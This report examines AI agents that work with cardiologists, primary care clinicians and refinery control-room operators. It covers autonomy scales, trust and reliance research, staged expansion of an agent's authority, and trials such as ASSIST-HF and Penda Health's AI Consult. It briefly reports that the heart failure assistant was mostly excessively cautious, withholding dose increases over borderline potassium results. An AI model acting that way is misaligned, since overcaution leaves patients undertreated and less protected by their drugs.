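# AI agents working alongside clinicians and plant operators: human oversight, trust and adoption

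## AI agents, clinicians and control rooms: the background

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools or data, and can recommend, prepare or carry out actions. Hospitals have begun to use agents alongside doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and process plants such as refineries and chemical works have begun to use them alongside control room operators. People in these jobs already make decisions that can be dangerous. In most of these deployments, a person keeps some power to decide. Researchers study how much power that person has, when they have it, and whether anyone can use it well on a busy day.

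### Two examples

At the Lister Hospital in England, 60 patients with newly diagnosed heart failure joined a randomised pilot trial called ASSIST-HF SIRIO. Doctors treat this condition, in which the heart pumps too weakly, with several classes of drug, and raise most doses in steps as far as blood pressure, kidney function and potassium allow. *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization* (Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026) describes how the half of the trial with an AI assistant worked. Every two weeks, a research administrator with no medical or nursing qualification asked the patient scripted questions and typed the answers into a web page, along with blood pressure, heart rate, weight and recent blood results. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, retrieved passages from a library of heart failure guidelines and used them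 to recommend whether to start each class of drug, raise its dose or hold off. A consultant cardiologist who was not in the room accepted, changed or rejected the recommendation and issued any prescription.

The industrial example comes from TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, and its delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy leftover oil until it cracks into lighter products. The unit's turbines need a steady supply of high-pressure steam. When the pressure dips, compressors can shut themselves down, and the plant may have to burn off gas through its flare. Automation World's *Use of Predictive AI in the Oil & Gas Industry Offers Lessons*, a vendor's account, attributes the dips to power fluctuations that disrupted steam generation and gave operators no warning. In October 2024, TotalEnergies and Honeywell, which supplies the plant's control system, began piloting software that forecasts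 the dips so that operators can cut steam to less critical equipment before the pressure falls.

The forecasts gave operators 10 to 18 minutes more notice than they had before, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery, presented that range at Honeywell's user conference. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* gives an average of 12 minutes before an alarm.

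### Signing an order, running a console

An order is a clinician's instruction for a drug, a test or a treatment. Before signing a drug order, the prescriber checks the dose against the patient's kidney function, allergies and other medicines, and considers whether the drug still makes sense for this patient. The signature allows a pharmacist to dispense the proposed drug and a nurse to give it, and it makes the prescriber professionally responsible for the result. In the heart failure trial, the cardiologist signed orders without seeing the patients at the visit, relying on information that a layperson had collected using a script. A wrong blood pressure reading at that stage could mislead both the assistant and its supervisor.

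Operators monitor and adjust a plant through a computer system called a distributed control system. Most of the minute-to-minute regulation is automatic. The operator enters a setpoint, a target for a temperature, pressure, flow or level, and a controller keeps comparing the measurement with the target and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference. The operator changes setpoints when the feed or schedule changes, switches a controller to manual when it works poorly, sends colleagues outside to check a pump, and responds to alarms, which sound when a measurement crosses a preset limit. One fault can set off a long string of alarms. To find the fault, the operator needs situation awareness, an understanding of the current state of the process and what will happen next. Clinicians need the same understanding of a patient.

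Plants also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, which shuts equipment down without operator action when a measurement reaches a dangerous value. Engineers keep it apart from the distributed control system so that a single fault cannot disable both.

### What makes something an agent

Clinicians and plant operators worked with automation before AI agents arrived. A risk score turns a patient's data into one number, such as the chance of getting worse overnight, and leaves the next step to the staff. An alarm compares a measurement with a limit. A fixed controller acts on the process continuously, but it follows a rule that an engineer tuned for a narrow job. An agent works through a series of steps. It fetches data, consults a document or runs a calculation, and uses the result to choose what to do next.

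*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* distinguishes agents from traditional decision support by the actions they can take. Traditional systems mostly stop at a warning or a recommendation, while an agent can query the health record, retrieve a guideline or write a structured report while producing its answer. TechTarget makes a similar distinction in industry between the logic controllers that already run machinery and agents that interpret signals, coordinate work and recommend actions around it. It adds that the use of such agents in production is still limited.

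By this standard, the heart failure assistant is a modest agent. The steam forecast is a borderline case, closer to a very good alarm, because it predicts one pressure and raises an alert. The wider Honeywell product fits the standard better, since it also assembles guidance on alarms from past events, past responses and plant drawings.

The line between AI agents and older, simpler tools matters because much of the evidence on professionals working with AI comes from those tools. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, physicians chose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, then saw an AI suggestion. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, covers dose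 advice for hospital staff, adaptive dose calculators and systems that deliver insulin automatically, and warns that "AI-assisted" can refer to different kinds of technology.

Findings like these apply to agents when a professional still reviews a piece of advice and decides, but they apply less well to long chains of steps, where an early mistake may not be visible in the final recommendation.

### Who acts and who consents

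Human in the loop means that a person must decide or approve before an action takes effect. Human on the loop means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A diagram from AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, adds human out of the loop, where the AI decides and acts without human review. (Legal duties of oversight are a further layer, and do not always follow these labels.)

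"In the loop" can describe two different jobs. In advisory mode, the agent informs or recommends, and the professional carries out any action. At an approval gate, the agent prepares an action, and the professional must consent before it goes ahead. A cardiologist who reads the advice "raise the beta-blocker" has to work out the order and write the prescription, but at an approval gate only has to approve a prescription the agent has already written. A third arrangement, bounded autonomy, lets the agent act within preset limits without consent for each action. Engineers use the term "closed loop control" when the system's output changes the process directly, without a person having to enter that output.

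In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Liu and Liu (2026) arrange these possibilities on a five-level scale of clinical autonomy. It runs from informational support (A0) through advisory decision support (A1), human-confirmed execution (A2) and bounded delegated action (A3) to adaptive autonomous management (A4). They set the level by who has authority to execute the action and whether a person must authorise it in each case. They also describe an arrangement by how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead the system acts and whether its scope can change, but these features do not set the level.

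Two boundaries on the scale matter most. Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. At this step the software first prepares something executable, and a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before its release. Oracle Health's agent, for example, is at this boundary. It listens to a consultation and, according to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026), drafts prescriptions, referrals, and orders for laboratory tests and imaging during the visit.

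The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary, where case-by-case consent ends. A pilot in Utah is moving software across this boundary. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that a Doctronic system renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written, and that a physician reviews every recommendation in the opening phase. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* says that, under the agreement with the state, this review of individual renewals stops after a physician has overseen the first 250. The drugs and the software can stay the same while the level changes from A2 to A3. For this reason, Liu and Liu classify a task and its action within a particular workflow rather than giving each product a single grade.

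The table applies the scale to both examples. Liu and Liu wrote the scale for clinical systems, so the refinery column is an illustration. Most entries in both columns are hypothetical.

| Level | The professional's part | Heart failure clinic | Refinery coker (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 Informational support | Interprets the information and decides | Agent shows the potassium trend and the guideline passage | Agent forecasts a dip in steam pressure |
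| A1 Advisory decision support | Weighs the advice and carries out any action | Agent recommends a higher dose; the cardiologist writes the prescription | Agent recommends which equipment should give up steam |
| A2 Human-confirmed execution | Authorises each prepared action | Agent drafts the prescription, which waits for a signature | Agent lines up the valve moves, which wait for the operator |
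| A3 Bounded delegated action | Sets limits beforehand and supervises | Agent raises doses within a preset range | Agent cuts steam to equipment on a preset list |
| A4 Adaptive autonomous management | Oversees the arrangement as a whole | Agent runs the drug plan for months and revises it | Agent manages the steam balance and revises its own strategy |

The heart failure assistant belongs at A1 because the cardiologist issued the prescriptions. The Port Arthur alert is harder to place. It is A0 if it only forecasts a dip, but A1 if a forecast that plainly calls for action counts as advice. Raters could reasonably disagree about this, and Liu and Liu ask for independent tests of whether different raters assign the same level.

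The scale is also harder to apply outside the clinic. Plants gave up case-by-case consent for ordinary control long ago, and nobody approves each movement of a valve. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a more ambitious case at the refiner Big West, where a closed loop optimiser, trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, controls a distillation column by adjusting the heat supplied at the bottom and the temperature of the liquid returned at the top. Read literally, the scale puts this optimiser at A3, but it puts a simple level controller at roughly A3 too, because it measures delegated authority and not how sophisticated or new the software is.

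Level numbers do not match across scales either. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts advisory systems at level 2, while Liu and Liu put them at A1. The same term can also have different meanings. On a scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "consultant" describes an AI that a human calls on for help, but in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) it describes the human, whom the agent asks for expertise while it leads the work.

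Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional, and hold that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. Devin Mann's blood pressure programme at NYU Langone Health uses an AI assistant, but a human still decides on dose changes. Mann expects that human to be gone in five years. His colleague Paul Testa argues, in MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop*, that these changes follow established guidelines and objective home readings, while the present system can take six to nine months to bring a patient to their target blood pressure. That is a decent argument for removing the human from this one task.

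### Trust, reliance and adoption

Trust is a person's attitude that the agent will help them reach their goal under uncertainty. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's output, whether they follow, change or reject it. Researchers often infer reliance from decisions that people change after seeing the agent's advice. Adoption is sustained use in routine work, not just a purchase, a pilot or a stated willingness to use the agent.

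Port Arthur shows how trust, reliance and adoption can differ. Klein told the conference that operators recognised the steam forecasts as a valuable tool, which is a second-hand report of trust. He also cited at least two alerts that operators had acted on, which is evidence of reliance. Adoption is less clear. Control Global reports that the steam project started in May 2025 and closed a year later, which leaves open whether the alerts have become part of routine work. Two other models in the same pilot each reached about 75% accuracy. TotalEnergies did not retain the one that predicted drum levels, because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions outside the model. Klein saw strong potential in the other, which forecasts when heater tubes need to be cleared of coke and whose output matched what operators knew from experience.

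Trust in an agent should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. A doctor who trusts an agent too little rejects good advice. Too much trust can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, against other available evidence. For example, an operator who has come to expect a warning may take its absence as proof that the steam supply is fine. Deskilling, the loss of a professional's unaided ability after working with automation, is a slower problem that leaves the person responsible for catching mistakes less able to do so.

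### How the two workplaces differ

The clinical and plant examples differ most obviously in speed, which determines how much of the available time an approval step takes up. The heart failure patients had visits every two weeks, with blood tests beforehand, so a cardiologist's review took up little of that time. On the coker, an operator who spends five minutes checking a forecast uses up a quarter to a half of the warning time. This difference comes more from the tasks than from the industries. Intensive care doctors adjust blood pressure drugs quickly, while the heater model at Port Arthur works over a cycle of about a month.

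The number of cases limits what researchers can learn about an agent. A clinic makes similar decisions for many patients, and researchers can assign those patients at random, as in the heart failure pilot, which had 30 in each arm. A refinery may have only one coker. If it produces two usable alerts a year, an agent that gets one alert in a hundred wrong would make about one error in fifty years. This is probably part of why there is so much more clinical evidence, and why industrial claims so often rest on reports from a vendor and its customer. But the larger number of cases also means that a faulty rule in a clinical agent can reach many patients before anyone notices a pattern.

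Both settings involve some effects that can be reversed and some that cannot. A cardiologist can lower a dose at the next visit but cannot undo a dangerous rise in potassium that happened in between. Operators can restart a tripped compressor, but they cannot recover the flared gas or undo a fire or an explosion. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* concludes that human oversight matters most before high-consequence or irreversible actions, and matters little as a nominal final review. Holding back can also cause harm. In the heart failure trial, the cardiologist and the assistant agreed on 93.4% of recommendations by the end of treatment, and Navarese (2026), in *Reply*, says that the disagreements mainly reflected excessive caution by the assistant, for instance over borderline potassium results. A patient on too low a dose gets less of the drug's protection, and in a plant, steam pressure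 keeps falling while an operator hesitates.

The cardiologist could reject any recommendation, a pharmacist can query a prescription, and a patient can decline the tablet, but each of them must first notice a problem. The assistant also had automatic limits that barred it from raising doses when it detected warning signs, but these were part of the assistant itself. In a plant, an operator can ignore the advice or switch a controller to manual, and a separate safety system still acts if everyone misses the danger. However, an emergency shutdown causes the flaring and lost production that the steam warnings were meant to prevent.

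## How professionals come to trust an agent

Cardiologists and console operators don't have time to check everything an agent does, so they must decide how much to rely on it. Lee and See argue in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, that trust guides this decision when a system is too complex to understand fully and no written procedure covers the situation. They describe trust as an attitude that is shaped by a person's beliefs about the system and that shapes whether the person intends to use it. Circumstances then affect whether the person acts on that intention. An operator may trust an agent but not use it because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand, and a junior doctor on a short-staffed night may follow one she distrusts.

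### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three types. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A cardiologist might trust the heart failure assistant because its dose advice has mostly been sound (performance), because it looks up guideline passages before answering (process), or because its developers built it to adjust these particular drugs (purpose).

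People also use one basis for trust to make inferences about another. A doctor who knows that the assistant works from guidelines can guess, before seeing it fail, that it will do badly with a patient the guidelines don't cover. Trust with only one basis is fragile. An operator who trusts steam forecasts only because they have been correct so far has no way to interpret the first bad one. A colleague who knows that the model has no data on a particular boiler can attribute the error to that boiler and keep using the forecasts for the rest of the plant.

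Process is probably the hardest of the three to judge in an agent built on a language model, because the agent can produce a fluent rationale for almost anything. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that explanations can oversimplify or misrepresent how a system reached its output. A correct recommendation can come with a wrong explanation, or vice versa.

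Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, and that it should also have resolution and specificity. Resolution means that a large change in what the system can do produces a large change in trust. Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. An operator with specific trust might rely on a vendor's steam forecast but not its drum-level forecast, and on neither while the unit is starting up.

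### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described the misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation so much that people monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

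Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is. Suppose an agent warns of an event that happens on one shift in 100. It catches 90% of these events and gives a false warning on 5% of the other shifts. Over 1,000 shifts, it catches nine of the ten events and raises about 50 false warnings, so only about 15% of its warnings are real. Operators who start to ignore its warnings are responding sensibly to that record, but they will also ignore the warnings of nine real events.

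Abuse occurs when designers automate functions, and managers install them, without due regard for the effect on human performance. It can cause both misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). For example, a hospital that sends a physician far more drafts than she can read makes misuse very likely, whatever she thinks of the agent.

### Feedback and visible errors

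Professionals learn about an agent from the results of using it, but those results are often hard to interpret, so repeated use may not bring trust into line with performance. If the coker's operators cut steam use after a warning and the pressure holds, they cannot tell whether they prevented a dip or reacted to a false alarm. In the heart failure clinic, an excessive dose may show up in the next blood test, but no test can show that a higher dose would have prevented a hospital admission. The cardiologist therefore sees more of the harm when the agent's doses are too high than when they are too low.

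Even clear feedback can misdirect trust. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments on how people respond to a forecasting model after seeing its mistakes. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Before the paid round, some people made 15 practice forecasts, some saw a statistical model's forecasts, some did both and some did neither. All but the last group also saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

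In five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model made more accurate forecasts than people did. Four of the experiments varied what participants saw before choosing between the model and a human forecaster. In those four, seeing the model perform made participants less likely to choose it, a tendency the researchers named algorithm aversion. This was generally true even of participants who had seen the model beat the human, although in one experiment the effect in that group was not statistically significant. In the first experiment, participants who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among those who had seen no results. The human forecasters made larger errors, but seeing those errors significantly lowered confidence in them in only one of the four experiments.

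Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which was to let people adjust a model's forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict pupils' results in a maths test and told them that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

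The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose a model they could not change. The share was 71% when they could move its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5 and 68% for up to 2. People who could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 5 on average.

A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether this willingness survives feedback. Participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned their average error and chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some form. In the second round, people who adjusted the model within the 10-percentile limit were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, people who adjusted it freely by 20.3, and people who relied on themselves by 24.5. Being able to adjust the model made it acceptable to people, but the limited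 adjustments did not significantly improve on the untouched model, which was off by 18.2.

### Would experts behave the same way?

The participants in these experiments were laboratory volunteers and online workers who could earn at most $10 in bonuses. Evidence on experts is mixed. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which expertise in the subject reduced people's reliance on algorithmic forecasts and worsened their performance. But Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. A console operator knows the process well and also works with automatic controllers all day, so neither study settles how she would treat an agent.

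Professionals also have information that the laboratory participants lacked. The participants received the same variables as the model, so their adjustments could add little. A doctor can see that a patient is breathless, and an operator can hear from a colleague outside that a pump sounds wrong. Overrides based on such facts could improve on the agent's output, but those that come from a general dislike of being corrected by software will probably have the same effect as in the experiments.

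Limiting adjustments protected accuracy in the experiments, but in a hospital or a plant it would also stop professionals from correcting gross errors. A cardiologist who could change a recommended dose by only a tenth, for example, could not fix one that was badly wrong. Professionals need the power to reject advice outright, which is closer to the free adjustment that produced worse forecasts. Experts may well also value having some control, but that doesn't mean a token amount is enough when someone could get hurt.

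An organisation can also learn about its agent from overrides. Imubit, which sells optimisation software to process plants, recommends that operators check each suggested setpoint, override it when necessary and note their reasons. The company claims that this feedback improves the model and builds trust, but gives no data. An override record shows only that the operator and the agent disagreed, so someone still has to find out which was right, without assuming it was the operator.

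### Expanding authority in stages

Suppliers of industrial agents propose to build trust by giving an agent a small role first and enlarging it as the evidence accumulates. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, makes this case in an August article for Honeywell, which sells such systems and so has an interest in the answer. On his plan, an agent first gives operators earlier warnings and better context, then takes on more responsibility within defined operating boundaries, and finally runs a closed loop. He places the Port Arthur alerts near the start of this progression and a Honeywell pilot at Borouge's Ruwais site at its far end. (He puts the Port Arthur warning time at up to 10 minutes, less than the refinery's own engineer reported.)

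Ford argues that each step supplies evidence for the next, and he asks for explicit rules on what an agent may recommend and what it may execute. He gives no numerical performance threshold for moving an agent up a step, and no condition for moving it back down. A fuller plan would start by running the agent silently and add an approval stage between advice and bounded autonomy. Each move between stages would then need a different kind of evidence.

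In silent running, the agent reads live data and records what it would have advised, but nobody sees the output. When operators act on a steam warning and nothing goes wrong, they can't tell whether the warning was false or their action prevented the problem. Silent running avoids this because nobody acts on the agent's forecasts, so they can be compared fairly with what happens. Before staff see any advice, they need to know how many real events the agent caught and how many false warnings it raised on their own patients or equipment. Results from another hospital or refinery can justify starting the trial but can't replace it.

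Once an agent gives advice, the evidence must show that it is accurate, that professionals decide better with it than without it, and that they notice when it is wrong. Before the agent starts preparing actions, the details of those actions must also be tested, because it can correctly advise raising a patient's beta-blocker dose and then prepare a prescription with the wrong strength or the wrong patient's name.

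A high approval rate is a poor argument for moving an agent to bounded autonomy. If a cardiologist approves 98 of 100 drafts, the agent may be excellent, or the cardiologist may have stopped reading the drafts. To find out which, independent reviewers would need to judge a sample without knowing whether she had approved them. They should count the errors in the agent's original drafts, before her corrections, because such errors will reach patients once she stops reviewing each case.

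The number of cases matters too. If *n* independent cases contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. It therefore takes about 300 clean cases to show that serious errors occur less than 1% of the time. Even if the 250 reviewed renewals in the Utah pilot contained no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. A plant agent that acted once a week would need almost six years to reach 300 cases, and each software update would make the earlier cases less informative. Simulators can supply rare emergencies faster, but only those that someone thought to include.

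As Ford says, each step provides some evidence for the next, but the evidence is weaker than his account suggests. Predicting that steam pressure will fall is a different task from choosing which equipment should lose its steam. Lee and See's idea of specificity applies here, because an operator who has learned to trust the agent's warnings has learned little about whether to trust its choice of equipment.

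### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers can't tell whether people catch an agent's mistakes just from the share of its advice they follow. Someone who accepts everything from an agent that is right 95% of the time will look like a good judge of it. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that avoid this problem, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. For both measures, the person makes a decision, sees the agent's advice, and then decides again.

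- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the agent was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the person was right at first and the agent was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person keeps the right answer.

Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the agent gave the same answer, because those cases do not clearly show reliance on the agent (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023).

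An invented example shows how the measures work. A clinician and an agent assess the same 100 cases. The clinician alone would be right in 70 and the agent alone in 80.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the clinician does after seeing the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Only the agent | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Only the clinician | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
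| Neither | 10 | Remains wrong | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 79 |

Relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The pair is right in 79 cases, more than the clinician alone but slightly fewer than the agent alone. If the clinician had always known whose answer to use, they would have been right in 90.

If *a* is relative AI reliance and *b* is relative self-reliance, the pair gets 60 + 20*a* + 10*b* cases right. With *a* at 75%, the pair beats the agent only if the clinician keeps her correct answer in at least six of the ten cases where the agent is wrong and she is right. That is a demanding standard, but the total treats every case as equally serious, so it isn't enough to justify letting the agent work alone. If the four mistakes that the clinician stopped were dangerous overdoses, and most of her own errors were harmless delays, stopping the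 overdoses would outweigh getting one fewer case right.

### Why trust scores can mislead

A trust questionnaire captures a general attitude, while the two measures depend on the 30 cases in which only one party is right. The other 70 cases can still affect that attitude, since the agent confirms the clinician's correct answer in 60 of them and may confirm her mistake in the other ten. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

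Suppose months of agreement raise the clinician's trust score and she stops checking the agent's advice. She still follows it in 21 of the 30 cases, but now more or less at random. On average, she switches in 14 of the 20 cases where she should and holds firm in 3 of the 10 where she should not switch. Both measures have fallen, and the pair is right in 77 cases, despite her higher trust score.

If her trust rises further and she follows the agent in 27 of the 30, again at random, the averages become 18 and 1. The pair is back to its original 79 correct decisions. But she now stops one of the agent's mistakes, down from four, and neither the accuracy figure nor the trust score shows this drop.

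Experiments confirm that trust scores are only loosely linked to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance on the system, while people who used its explanations tended to report more. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people can check less as their trust scores rise. In an older experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for the comparison group, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the scale.

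Explanations are a popular way to build trust, and they seem to help people more with accepting good advice than with resisting bad advice. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that many earlier studies found that explanations made appropriate reliance worse.

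Most of this evidence comes from people outside the professions concerned. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices. Even medical tasks may be tested on laypeople, as in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which applied the two measures to a choice between a common cold, influenza and dengue. Raees and Papangelis also report that few studies follow how reliance develops over time, the process that a staged plan depends on.

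The measures are also awkward to use at work. They require a correct answer, which plant staff may never learn if the operator intervened. They also require the professional to make a first decision before seeing the advice, but with an approval gate the professional normally starts from the agent's draft. Asking for a first decision would produce better data and might produce better decisions, since Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, a family of designs that make people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. Where there is no time to decide first, as on the coker, operators would have to practise on a simulator or on past events.

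## Agents that advise clinicians

An advisory agent has only the information that someone has measured or typed about a patient, so it can't compensate if nobody asked the patient an important question. Its advice could steer the clinician's thinking if it arrives before she has formed a view, but if it arrives later, she may already have told the patient what happens next. Designers also have to set the threshold for interrupting her high enough to avoid frequent false alarms but low enough that the agent still flags real mistakes.

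Researchers have tested these choices in simulated cases and in live care. A simulated case is a written summary of a patient with questions attached. Experts can score the answers, but the exercise leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as asking about symptoms and examining the patient. Studies in live care include that work and can follow patients afterwards, but often there is no agreed right answer for judging the clinician's decision.

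### Pairs that scored lower than the AI alone

Early results from pairing physicians with AI models were disappointing, even though the physicians could draw on both their own knowledge and the model's. In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues tested physicians on simulated cases. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports that access to a general-purpose language model did not significantly improve the physicians' scores, and that physicians with the model did significantly worse than the model alone. The model's median score was 92%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that human-AI pairs often did worse than the better partner alone.

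Later reviews are a little more encouraging. Peng Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and an AI together rarely do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone, according to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise found that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

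To beat both members, the pair needs a clinician who can tell which of them is right, as in the 100-case example earlier.

### Who judges first

Everett and colleagues thought a better way of working together might solve the problem. They gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions for collaborating on a diagnosis and recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six simulated cases based on real patients. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

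In one arm, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before writing their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google or a medical reference site. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response and decided whether to revise their answers. In both arms, the system could also show where the physician and the model agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

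Physicians averaged 75% before seeing any AI output, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The model alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the median). Neither AI-assisted group differed significantly from the model alone. The trial used the same cases and scoring scheme as Goh and colleagues, so it suggests that a structured way of working can help physicians where plain access to a model did not. However, its participants were also more experienced with AI, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier study.

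Overall scores differed by only three percentage points between the two orders. That gap could easily be due to chance, and Everett and colleagues had enough participants to detect only a gap of about ten points. But physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would most directly affect a patient's care, and this difference was statistically significant.

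The AI's advice could also make physicians' answers worse. Among physicians who answered first, the AI's second opinion raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lowered it in 12. In each arm, at least 96% of physicians agreed that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

Physicians may anchor on an answer they see early, or stay too close to it. Everett and colleagues found signs that the model does something similar. When the physician answered first, the model received that answer with the case and was instructed to disregard it while forming its own view. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but 3% of the time when the model did. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should probably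 withhold the physician's answer until the model has given its own.

The 52-study analysis also supports early advice, because clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. But the best order probably depends on whether the clinician or the model is better at the task. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model scored 12 points higher than the unaided physicians, so anything that moved them towards its answers tended to help. With a weaker model, or with patients unlike those it handles well, moving towards its answers would lower their scores. The trial's format also made the model look better, because the relevant facts had already been gathered into written summaries.

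### AI Consult and the timing of alerts

The largest body of evidence on language-model advice in live care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then treat everything from coughs to chronic disease. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* how Penda developed AI Consult, a tool to check the officers' work.

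In the first version, from February 2024, officers clicked a button to ask for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In January 2025, Penda replaced it with a version that runs automatically in the background. When an officer fills in an important field, such as diagnosis or medications, and moves to another, the record system sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

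Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a serious safety problem and opens a window that the officer must read and acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave her decision unchanged. AI Consult is barely an agent, since the record system controls when the model runs and the model doesn't choose any further steps. It is a clear example of advisory mode, and its advice arrives after the clinician has made her own judgement.

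Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Checking after each field gave officers the advice while they could still use it. This worked only if they typed during the visit, so Penda coached those who had been writing their notes afterwards to do so. Advice also lagged behind the consultation when many officers used the tool at once, and engineers had to rebuild it to answer in under three seconds on average. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models, even though those might handle difficult questions better.

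Penda also had to adjust the threshold for a red alert. It decided that missing vital signs, such as temperature or blood pressure, should always trigger one, because an officer can't choose tests or diagnose safely without them. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed too much about how Penda's officers took notes, so Penda relaxed the rule. The green tick was useful too, because without it officers sat waiting in case an alert was about to appear.

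### Getting clinicians to respond

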